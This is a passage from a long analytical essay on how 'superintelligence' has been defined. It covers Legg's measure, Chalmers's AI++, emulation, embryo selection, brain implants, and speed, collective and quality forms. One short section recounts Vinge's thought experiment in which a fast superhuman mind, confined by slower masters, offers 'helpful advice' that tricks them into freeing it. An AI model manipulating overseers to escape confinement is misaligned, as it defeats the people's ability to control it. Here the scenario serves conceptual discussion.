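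The two can disagree even in a tiny example. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest descriptions take 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Person's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.325 | 0.375 |

Under Legg's measure, success in simple environments makes up for failure in a complex one, so the machine has the higher total although it earns nothing in the most complex environment. Bostrom instead compares the machine with people one domain at a time, and a machine that wins in only two of three domains has not won in virtually all of them.

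An advantage of this measure is that nobody has to draw up a list of domains. The sum already includes every environment that a computer could simulate, weighted by the length of its description. But the weights fall so steeply with length that an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts about 10³⁰ times less. A world with people in it presumably takes a very long description, so skill at consoling a friend or running a hospital would hardly affect the total.

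The measure also makes no reference to humans. Using it to define superintelligence would require calculating a person's score and deciding how far above it a machine must be. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The length of a description also depends on the programming language used, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

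Even with exact scores, "greatly" would be hard to express. The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in any environment, so no agent can score more than 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that would need unlimited computing power. If the best human scored 0.6, a definition that required a machine to double the human score would exclude even AIXI.

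### Chalmers's AI+ and AI++

In 2010 David Chalmers defined three levels of artificial intelligence, each by comparison with humans. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

AI+ has no minimum margin, so a machine very slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person alive would qualify, but it would not be a superintelligence under either Chalmers's or Bostrom's definition. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse helps readers picture the margin required for AI++, which Bostrom's word "greatly" does not.

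But the size of that margin depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a mouse scores 5 on an intelligence scale and the most intelligent human scores 100. If distance means difference, the human is 95 points ahead of the mouse and AI++ begins at 195. If it means ratio, the human scores twenty times as much as the mouse and AI++ begins at 2,000. Chalmers did not need to choose, because he wanted to argue that machines would eventually get very far ahead, and either threshold would satisfy that. Someone certifying an actual machine would need to know which one applied.

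Chalmers compares overall intelligence, whereas Bostrom compares performance domain by domain. A machine could be more intelligent than any single person, and so count as AI+, without beating the best chemist at chemistry or the best novelist at writing novels.

The choice of human matters much less when the margin is as large as Chalmers's. Brundage reports that Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, suggested that Einstein and a "village idiot" are probably closer together in intelligence than Einstein and a superintelligence. If a typical human scores 95 on the scale with the mouse, and differences are measured from that human, AI++ would begin at 185 instead of 195. If Bostrom had a margin of that size in mind, it makes little difference whether "humans" in his 2014 definition means the best humans or typical ones. The choice matters a lot if "greatly" means only twice as good, as in the earlier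 example.

### The complaint that intelligence is undefined

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence complained that Bostrom's book never defines intelligence. He compared intelligence with precision in engineering. Machine tools have long made other tools more precisely than any human hand could, and engineers can measure the improvement because they define precision by the tolerance of the finished parts. They also know that physical limits stop the process. Lawrence argued that without a similar definition of intelligence, it is hard to say where its growth would stop.

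Near the start of the book, Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. This doesn't fully answer Lawrence, because it gives no way to measure intelligence. A better answer is that the definition of superintelligence compares performance, which doesn't require a measure of intelligence. People can compare performance in a domain without a theory of what produces it, just as they could tell which of two baths was hotter long before physicists defined temperature. Lawrence's objection is stronger against predictions about how fast intelligence would grow or where it would stop, because those predictions treat intelligence as a quantity.

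Lawrence also argued that a superintelligence might be impossible. Humans can tell one another only a tiny part of what they think, while computers can share nearly everything. He suspected that emotional intelligence results from this bottleneck, since people who cannot read each other's thoughts have to model them. A machine without the bottleneck might then be unable to surpass humans in every respect. But Bostrom's 2014 definition only requires it to surpass them in "virtually all" domains, and emotional intelligence could be an exception. The argument would be a greater problem for the 1998 definition, which names social skills. Even to meet that definition, the machine would only have to perform better than people, possibly by a different method.

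### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, objects that the book uses "intelligence" in three ways:

- **A range of abilities:** being able to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can.
- **A single quantity:** a general effectiveness that one number could measure.
- **Planning:** skill at prediction and at choosing means to an end.

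Fodor argues that Bostrom's argument depends on switching between these meanings. The claim that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI systems relies on intelligence as a range of human abilities, including design. The claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially relies on intelligence as a quantity, since only a quantity can grow at a rate proportional to its size. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, Fodor sees no reason why improving one should improve the rest.

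A commenter on Fodor's post called the single quantity a "red herring", because an AI system could improve several abilities at once. Chalmers had already given a more careful version of this reply. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, credits Chalmers with showing that a vague concept of intelligence is no objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument holds even if intelligence is a confusing mixture of capacities, provided some important ones can keep improving.

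Chalmers's version of the argument needs one capacity that helps to increase itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, and needs the other capacities we care about to increase along with it. If each generation of machines were 20 percent better at design than the one before, but only 1 percent better at dealing with people, then after ten generations design skill would have grown about sixfold and social skill by about 10 percent. Design skill would have exploded, but by Bostrom's definition the result need not be a superintelligence. Chalmers's reply therefore shows that Fodor's objection isn't fatal, but only experiments could settle whether the abilities really rise together.

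Robin Hanson's view, which Brundage quotes, is close to Fodor's. Hanson regards "intelligence" as just a name for being better at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules, and infers that there is "no one place to improve it". His view is compatible with Bostrom's definition, which is also based on being better at many mental tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage thought such disagreements would not end without a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and that one might not be found.

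Goertzel raised the related objection that a "level of intelligence" is not well defined, because possible minds vary so widely that there may be no single most sensible way to rank them. This is probably true, but Bostrom's definition does not need a complete ranking. Suppose one machine scores 300 in mathematics and 200 in strategy, another scores 200 and 300, and the best human scores 100 in both. There may be no answer to which machine is more intelligent, but both are far ahead of the human. Goertzel did not doubt that machines could get that far ahead. He was objecting to Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, which does mention levels.

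Fodor's own objection to that claim concerns wisdom. Human cognitive abilities include thinking about moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine could do all this very well and still have no goal except to fill the universe with paperclips, a well-known example of an absurd goal. If he is right, a machine with such a goal would not be intelligent in the broad sense the definition requires.

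The answer again depends on the word "performance", because the 2014 definition covers the quality of a machine's moral philosophy but not the machine's response to it. A machine could write better moral philosophy than any human and be unmoved by its conclusions, as the commenter on Fodor's post suggested some famous intellectuals have been. Fodor may still be right that minds capable of such philosophy are rarely unmoved by it, but that would be a discovery about minds and wouldn't follow from the definition of "superintelligence".

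### After 2014

Bostrom does not appear to have replaced his 2014 definition. In 2018 he and two co-authors pictured a transition in which cheap, generally intelligent machines could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research. That scenario sets a different test, because a machine can replace a worker by doing the job equally well for less money, whereas the 2014 definition requires it to do the job far better. His 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, takes the idea of superintelligence as given and is mostly about how people might find purpose once machines can do everything for them.

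## Enhanced humans, brain uploads and networks as routes to superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 definition covers any "intellect", so a superintelligence need not be a machine. In chapter 2 of his book, Bostrom considers four routes besides AI: copying a brain into a computer, improving biological brains, connecting brains to computers, and organizing people better. He thought that having several routes made it more likely that at least one would succeed.

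The size of that effect depends on whether the routes can fail independently. If AI and the other four routes each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If all five depended on the same condition, the chance would stay at 30 percent. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, objected that the paths are few and "not independent". Bostrom's analysis partly supports the objection, because he expected work on several of the other routes to turn into work on AI.

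### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer simulation of a particular brain. Bostrom describes three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, perhaps by turning it into a kind of glass, then cut it into thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes.
2. **Translate.** Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, maps their connections and assigns each neuron a mathematical model of how its type behaves.
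3. **Simulate.** A powerful computer runs the combined model, which acts through a robot or in a virtual world.

Nobody would need to understand how thinking works, only how each type of neuron responds to signals.

A perfect upload would not by itself be a superintelligence. An upload of a typical person would score typical(d) in every domain, and an upload of the world's best physicist would only be as good as that physicist. Someone would have to speed the upload up, link many copies of it or improve its design before it met the definition. Bostrom also expected the first uploads to be imperfect. Some might have distorted personalities, and others might resemble infants, able to learn but with none of the original's memories.

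Bostrom thought emulation would very probably work eventually, because it needs better microscopes, software and computers but no new theory of the mind. He ruled it out for the following fifteen years or so, and cited a technical roadmap that suggested a date around mid-century. He still expected AI to arrive first, partly because programmers might learn enough from brain scans to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain.

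The main dispute is over how much detail a brain simulation needs. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that it would have to include individual molecules and is therefore infeasible. The same notes report a survey on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was chosen by 46 percent of respondents at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by zero percent of the most cited AI researchers.

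In 2014 Bostrom noted that nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had known how its 302 neurons connect since the 1980s, but not how strong the connections were or which ones excited or inhibited other neurons. Researchers have since mapped much larger networks of neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion synapses. A human brain has roughly a million times the volume of that sample.

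### Embryo selection

Bostrom expected only modest gains from better nutrition and schooling. He doubted that a drug could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, since evolution would probably have produced such an easy improvement already. He expected more from genetics.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the IQ gain from creating several embryos through in vitro fertilization (IVF) and implanting the one with the highest predicted IQ. The gain depends on how much the embryos differ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225. The estimate assumes that common genetic variants with additive effects account for half of this variance, and that half of that portion remains among embryos with the same parents. The variance among these embryos is therefore 56.25, which gives a standard deviation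 of 7.5 points.

The highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by a known number of standard deviations. For ten draws the number is about 1.54, so with a standard deviation of 7.5 points the expected gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points. The last column below applies the gains to a couple, or a starting population, with an average IQ of 100.

| Selection | Largest average gain | People today who would score higher |
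|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 39% |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 22% |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 11% |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 5% |
| Best 1 in 10, for five generations | under 65 points | about 7 in a million, at the limit |
| Best 1 in 10, for ten generations | under 130 points | nobody, at the limit |

These are upper bounds, because they assume that geneticists know the effect of every relevant variant. The gain grows with the square root of the variance they can predict, so predicting a quarter as much variance gives half the gain. A 2013 study claimed to explain 2.5 percent of the variance, a twentieth of what the table assumes, which would reduce the 11.5-point gain from ten embryos to about 2.6 points. Later estimates for ten embryos are also lower than the table's. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper bound at 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing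 science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points, and notes that one person's scores on tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

A single round of selection therefore falls far short of "greatly exceeds". *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the estimates, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But even the best of a thousand embryos would, on average, grow up to have a score that one person in twenty exceeds.

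Ten generations of selection might produce an IQ of up to 230, but that number is hard to interpret because IQ describes a person's rank in a population, and the highest rank among eight billion people corresponds to about 195. More cautiously, Bostrom thought the average person produced this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human in history. Such a person would apparently not meet his definition, which uses "greatly" rather than "somewhat". He still concluded that biotechnology could achieve "at least weak forms of superintelligence", and he suggested that a large, well-educated population of such people might qualify collectively.

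An enhanced individual may also lack the necessary breadth. A commenter on *SRG 4* argued that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann could not be an expert in every field at once, because study takes time and memory is limited. That person might surpass the best human in any one domain after a few years' work, but never in virtually all of them at the same time. Whether the person counts as superintelligent depends on whether the definition requires present performance or the capacity to learn.

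### Ten generations in a few years

With ordinary human generations, ten rounds of selection would take two or three centuries. Iterated embryo selection would shorten this by growing sperm and eggs from the stem cells of the best embryos, combining them to make new embryos, and repeating. If each round took six months, ten would take five years. *New Paper* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that, apart from emulation, this might be the only way of amplifying intelligence with effects large enough to change the prospects for safe AI.

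The main technical obstacle is making usable human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells by a different method, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

Parents can already pay to select among ordinary IVF embryos. In June 2025, the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a service that lets them compare embryos on predicted IQ as well as disease risks. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

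Bostrom considered biological enhancement clearly feasible but slow, because an embryo takes at least twenty years to become a productive adult. A reader in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with "person" in place of "machine". The logic is the same, since improving people is also an intellectual activity, but each generation has to grow up before it can improve the next. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 1998 that intelligence enhancement would have a relatively long takeoff.

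Enhanced people might matter most as AI researchers. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that enhancement would make machines overtake humans sooner rather than help humans keep up. He still thought enhancement was perhaps the most attractive path, because more competent people would then oversee the change.

### Brain–computer interfaces

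Vinge had been much more optimistic about building on human minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he called this approach intelligence amplification and expected it to be easier than pure AI because it starts with a mind that already works.

Some of Vinge's proposals involved direct links to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. The optic nerve connection would require detailed knowledge of the visual system and extremely precise electrodes. Giving the brain a new channel in addition to its existing ones would be harder still, so he suggested letting electrodes grow into place as an embryo's brain develops, starting with animals.

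Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from such a link. Surgery carries risks of infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and one study of Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants found that their verbal fluency and memory had worsened. More importantly, the retina already transmits nearly ten million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure, to a visual cortex that is very good at interpreting them. Thinking is slow because the brain needs time to make sense of information. A device that removed this limit would have to do the work of almost the whole brain. Bostrom regarded such a device as artificial general intelligence, and there would be no reason to implant it.

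Bostrom's argument is stronger for information entering the brain than for information leaving it. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries only about 39 bits per second, so a faster way to express thoughts could be useful. But Bostrom argued that every brain represents ideas in its own way. An interface that translated them for another brain would require such a detailed understanding of neural activity that its builders could probably make neuromorphic AI instead.

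None of this refutes Vinge's broader claim, because he also counted workstations, the Internet and better teamwork as amplification. Bostrom's point that a screen works about as well as an implant even supports those methods. A better test is Vinge's suggestion that people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams. Kasparov played in such a match in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat an engine playing alone. As engines improved, the human partners came to add very little.

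The same could happen in other domains. If a person scores 100, a machine 290 and the two together 300, the pair may qualify as a superintelligence, but the machine probably does too. Amplification is a separate route to superintelligence only while the pair qualifies and the machine alone does not.

Recent brain implants are still treatments. In August 2025 researchers at Stanford reported that they had decoded, with up to 74 percent accuracy, sentences that people with severe paralysis only imagined saying. Bostrom had foreseen an implant that picks up inner speech, but he thought it would hold little appeal for healthy people, who can already use a microphone and speech-recognition software. By September 2025 Elon Musk's company Neuralink had put its implants into twelve people with severe paralysis, who used them to control computers and other devices by thought.

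### Networks and organizations

The fourth route would improve how people work together without changing the individuals. Bostrom thought three things limit a group's intelligence: the abilities of its members, the effort of communicating, and distortions such as status contests and concealed information. Communication becomes a serious burden in large groups, since ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might improve a group's forecasts, and that reliable lie detectors might reduce deception.

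A network could meet the definition only if the whole group counts as one intellect. Bostrom allowed this, but that doesn't settle whether existing organizations already qualify. He thought better networks might eventually produce a weak collective superintelligence, but would more likely just help people solve problems, including how to build AI. Networks are already improving, so their benefits should come sooner than those of genetic selection, though he expected them to help with a narrower range of problems.

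He also considered Vinge's idea that the Internet might "wake up". He found it hard to believe that this would happen by accident. He thought it more plausible that engineers would keep adding better search methods and software agents until the system became intelligent, but it would then be an AI.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) instead treats combinations of humans and AI as a kind of cognition in their own right, alongside that of organisms with and without neurons. It grades systems by their capacity to sense, process and act on information, and regards the hybrids as a promising frontier. This approach is useful for describing systems that combine people and software, but it deliberately avoids sharp categories, so it offers no threshold at which a hybrid would become a superintelligence.

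### How the word came to mean AI

The meaning of "superintelligence" narrowed gradually. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge still listed intelligence amplification beside AI as a path to the Singularity. By September 2014, all the routes Bostrom described in The Conversation led to machine superintelligence, and enhanced humans appeared only as the people who might build it. The wider sense survived in Calum Chace's *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018), which imagined "a world in which humans become the superintelligences". But when OpenAI announced a team to control superintelligence in July 2023, it used the word for a technology without needing to explain that it meant AI.

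Bostrom's book probably contributed to the change despite its broad definition. The book ranks AI as the most likely route, and most of its later chapters are about controlling machines. AI then advanced much faster than the alternatives, so writers had little practical reason to mention enhanced people.

Replacing "intellect" with "AI system" excludes enhanced humans and purely human organizations from the definition. This makes little practical difference for now, since neither is likely to reach the threshold soon. Uploads are harder to classify, because an upload is software running on a computer, but its intelligence comes from a person's brain and nobody designed or trained it. If a law counted uploads as AI systems, a ban on superintelligence might forbid an uploaded person to improve her own mind.

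The narrower wording matters most for people and AI working together. Suppose a definition requires a large lead over humans in nineteen domains out of twenty. A company's AI has that lead in seventeen, but the staff and the AI together have it in all twenty. If a company can count as an "intellect", this one would be superintelligent, but its AI system would not. A regulator who tested only the software would find no superintelligence at the company, even if the team could do everything the law was meant to prevent.

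## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A company working with its AI may outdo any individual because it puts more minds on a problem. A single mind could also outdo others by thinking faster or better. Vinge distinguished faster thinking from better thinking in 1993, and Bostrom added groups of minds in 2014, which gave him three forms of superintelligence: speed, quality and collective.

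### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew his distinction while arguing that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely offer some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The masters would have little chance to react, because ten years for a prisoner would be about five minutes for them.

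Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human one but faster. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at a million times human speed is more than 57,000 years of thought.

Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living", though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. The argument makes it plausible that speed cannot make up for every shortcoming, but it is less clear that people have a shortcoming of that kind. People can write down what they work out and build on it, so a thousand years of human thought would accumulate in a way that a dog's would not.

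In his 1998 FAQ, Bostrom called the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. His example of the weak kind was an upload running at a thousand times human speed. He repeated the dog argument but drew a more cautious conclusion from it. He attributed to "some people" the belief that there could be minds no human brain could match, however fast it ran, and added that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

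### The three forms

In chapter 3 of the 2014 book, Bostrom kept both kinds under new names and added a form for groups.

| Form | Bostrom's definition | Comparator | Best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | a system that does "all that a human intellect can do", only "much faster" | a human intellect | long series of steps in a fixed order |
| Collective | many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" | every existing mind or group | tasks that split into parts or need many kinds of skill |
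| Quality | a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter" | a human mind | problems whose parts all depend on one another |

Bostrom uses "much faster" to mean several orders of magnitude. He doesn't take "all" literally, since he would still count a system that could do everything except dance a mazurka. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of an upload running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon and watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The teacup example is slightly exaggerated, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which the upload would experience as 75 minutes.

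Such a mind would find the physical world tediously slow, so Bostrom expects it to prefer digital work, or very small robotic limbs that can move quickly. Distance would also delay communication, so minds that fast might want to share a building. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

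A collective superintelligence has to meet the highest standard, because it must far outperform existing groups as well as individuals. Bostrom uses the early twenty-first century as the baseline. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, found the difference in standards strange. The commenter argued that if "superintelligence" means one level of ability for a machine and a much higher one for a group, it is hard to claim that anything special happens when a system reaches it.

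Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Phil Goetz, another commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, doubted that this would help much. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the way science is organized, because researchers in a field can pay attention to only so many results.

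Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had found each experiment much harder than the last. This explanation seems more plausible, because Goetz's implies that the world could shrink science to its size in 1700 and lose almost nothing. It also fits Bostrom's example better, since extra scientists still help when problems get harder, though each one helps less.

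Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as at least as far above people in quality of intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither speed nor numbers fully explains the human lead, because whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. He concludes that much of the lead must come from how the human brain is built.

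He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognize simple tunes but otherwise think normally. They lack a specialized neural mechanism, and there may be other useful ones that no human has. One candidate is Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", which would let a mind understand computer code as effortlessly as people interpret what they see.

### A year's thinking in nine hours

Suppose a problem would take one person a year of uninterrupted thought, or 8,760 hours. An upload of that person running a thousand times faster would finish in 8.76 hours. A thousand people could match the upload only if they divided the work into a thousand equal parts and did them all at once. They might come close if the task were searching a warehouse of documents for a lawsuit, but not if it were a proof in which every step depends on the one before, because the steps couldn't be done at the same time.

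In most tasks, only part of the work has to happen in order. If that part is a fraction *f* of the total, *N* people need 8,760 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*) hours. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that must happen in order | Upload at 1,000 times human speed | A thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 1% | 8.8 hours | 4 days |
| 10% | 8.8 hours | 37 days |
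| All | 8.8 hours | 1 year |

When only a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, the group takes a hundred times as long as the upload. A real group would take even longer, because the formula leaves out the time people spend explaining things to one another.

Thinking faster or adding more minds doesn't help much when a task depends on slow events in the world. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, an uploaded mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain must still wait five years for the result, which would feel to it like five thousand.

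### Direct and indirect reach

A system's direct reach is what it can do as it is, while its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building something better. Bostrom sees no definite ranking of the three forms by direct reach, because it depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how large the collective one is. He thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable in a vague sense. He notes that a solitary genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time* and doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal.

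Bostrom holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain could do a thousand years of AI research in one year, and could copy itself to form a group. A large enough group could design faster hardware. It might also become a quality superintelligence if its members linked closely enough to form a single mind.

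It is doubtful whether a speed superintelligence could create a quality superintelligence. A fast dog would never design a human-level mind, and a fast person would likewise fail to design a quality superintelligence if doing so takes ideas that people cannot have. But the human brain evolved through variation and selection, without any ideas. A fast mind could run a similar search on a computer without understanding what it found, although the search might take an extremely long time.

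Indirect reach can't be used to decide what counts as a superintelligence. Bostrom grants that if people can eventually build any of the three forms, humanity already has the same indirect reach as all three.

### Whether quality is only speed

Sullivan's argument against Vinge, that a person with pencil and paper could in principle follow any computation, is also a problem for Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence. If a person could work through every step of its thinking, its advantage might be only speed.

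Bostrom answers in an endnote that a system should be judged by what it can do with finite memory and in reasonable time. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out a program's steps, but presumably couldn't come up with general relativity. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* illustrated the point with a monkey that receives an extremely fast computer. The monkey may know that it wants unlimited bananas, but not which program would get them. A person who carries out a superintelligence's program by hand likewise relies on whoever wrote it.

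If a correct answer is easy to recognize, the person could in principle find the program by trying every one in turn. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of a thousand bits, and a millionfold increase in speed removes only six of those 301 zeros.

Another commenter made a weaker objection, that people make too many mistakes to carry out a long program. Someone who gets one step in twenty wrong has less than one chance in 10²² of completing a thousand steps correctly. But if the mistakes are independent, doing each step eleven times and taking the majority result raises the chance to about 99.4 percent.

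Increasing a mind's speed lets it finish everything it can already do sooner, by the same factor, while improving its quality may suddenly let it do things it could not do before. If a delivery company wants a route within 15 percent of the shortest possible, and its program never gets closer than 20 percent, running the program a thousand times faster will still not produce an acceptable route.

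The line between speed and quality is still blurry, because a designer can often turn speed into quality. In one model from the reading group's discussion, a mind considers every ordering of the ideas it is holding at once. Five ideas have 120 orderings and nine have 362,880, so holding nine takes about 3,000 times as much computation. A designer with hardware 3,000 times as fast could build either a fast mind that holds five ideas or a mind of ordinary speed that holds nine. An upload moved to that hardware without being redesigned would gain only speed. Bostrom says the distinction is blurred for AI systems that do not imitate the brain.

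### Whether a fast mind makes a group unnecessary

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, and at least as well. The fast mind can do the parts of a task one after another, without the overhead of communication. *Superintelligence 5* considers one counterexample, that people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, but answers that a single fast system could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

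This works for a system that can change its approach at will, but an upload might not be so flexible. An upload of one lawyer, run a thousand times faster, would still have that lawyer's habits and might repeat the same mistake throughout its extra hours. It could spend some of that time learning other fields, though a group of specialists starts with that knowledge. Groups can also act in many places at once; *are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of selling coffee in thousands of shops, which a single mind can't do by thinking faster unless it also controls thousands of machines.

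### A scale for quality

Speed has a natural unit and the members of a group can be counted, but nobody knows what it would mean for an intellect to be three times as good in quality. The wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, paraphrases the definition as "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is no more precise about how much more intelligent the system must be.

One way round this is to measure how much time a better mind saves. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes complex work as a task that people break into smaller and smaller subtasks until each can be done in one intuitive step. A less able programmer may choose a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. These inefficiencies multiply across levels of subtasks, so a programmer who needs 50% more work at each of ten levels needs 1.5¹⁰, or about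 58, times as much work in total.

On this account, the weaker programmer would match the stronger one on that project by working 58 times as fast. But the figure would change with the depth of the project, and some steps may be too hard for the weaker programmer at any speed. Quality can therefore be measured for each task, but not as a single number for a whole mind.

### Speed and the 2014 definition

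Bostrom presents all three forms as kinds of superintelligence, but whether a mind that is only faster "greatly exceeds" humans in virtually all domains depends on whether speed counts as part of performance. If a typical translator finishes ten pages a day and the best finishes twenty, an upload of the typical translator running a thousand times faster would finish ten thousand, far more than any human. But if the test is who can best translate a poem with no deadline, the upload may do no better than the person it was copied from.

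If it takes ten years of study to become an expert in a field, the upload could become an expert in twenty fields in 200 years, which is 73 days of outside time. However, its memory might fill up, and Bostrom wonders how long a human-like mind could work before it went mad or fell into a rut. Even with perfect memory, an upload that only matched a typical expert in every field would not greatly exceed the best experts.

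It also matters whose mind is running fast. Bostrom writes "a human intellect", which Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, changes to "a typical human mind". An upload of a typical person may lack the talent for the hardest mathematics at any speed, and would then fail in some domains where results matter more than time. If "all that a human intellect can do" instead means everything any human can do, the system must have Einstein's abilities as well as everybody else's, and passes much more easily.

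The result is clearer under the standard of Genewein and colleagues. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human does 10,000 years of thinking in the same period. If the problem could be divided perfectly among the experts, and the upload were as able as they are, it would fall short by a factor of twenty. It could still outperform them on a problem that had to be solved step by step.

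### Agents and long reasoning in current AI

Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with computer chips that run at two billion cycles a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* warns against concluding from such figures that AI systems think ten million times faster than humans. An AI model may need a great many operations to produce one word. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ can run the simulation at most a thousand times faster than the brain itself, whatever its clock speed.

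Developers can also make an AI system more capable by running many copies of it at once. If 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours to prove a difficult theorem, they would do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a hundred years without a break. Steps that depend on earlier ones would still have to fit into the 88 hours, so the agents could succeed only if they could divide the work well. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs suits a large group because a program can verify each part separately.

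The agents would count as smaller intellects under Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence if each worked independently. He excludes a single mind running on many processors. But solving one problem, however hard, does not show the superiority across "many very general domains" that the definition requires.

Experiments with smaller groups are consistent with the table above. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Amdahl's law predicts that extra workers will not help on such a task, but here they made the results worse, because coordination used up effort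 that a single agent could spend on the problem.

Letting a model reason longer about a question is the nearest thing to giving it a faster mind. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made a model continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, or only two more problems out of thirty. Longer reasoning can also do harm. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models simple counting puzzles with irrelevant details, and some became more distracted by the details the longer they reasoned.

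## Whether corporations, markets and scientific communities already qualify

A company working with its AI might count as superintelligent, which raises the question of whether some companies qualified long before AI. Bostrom ruled this out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, right after defining the term. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they "are not intellects", and in many fields they perform much worse than a human brain. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

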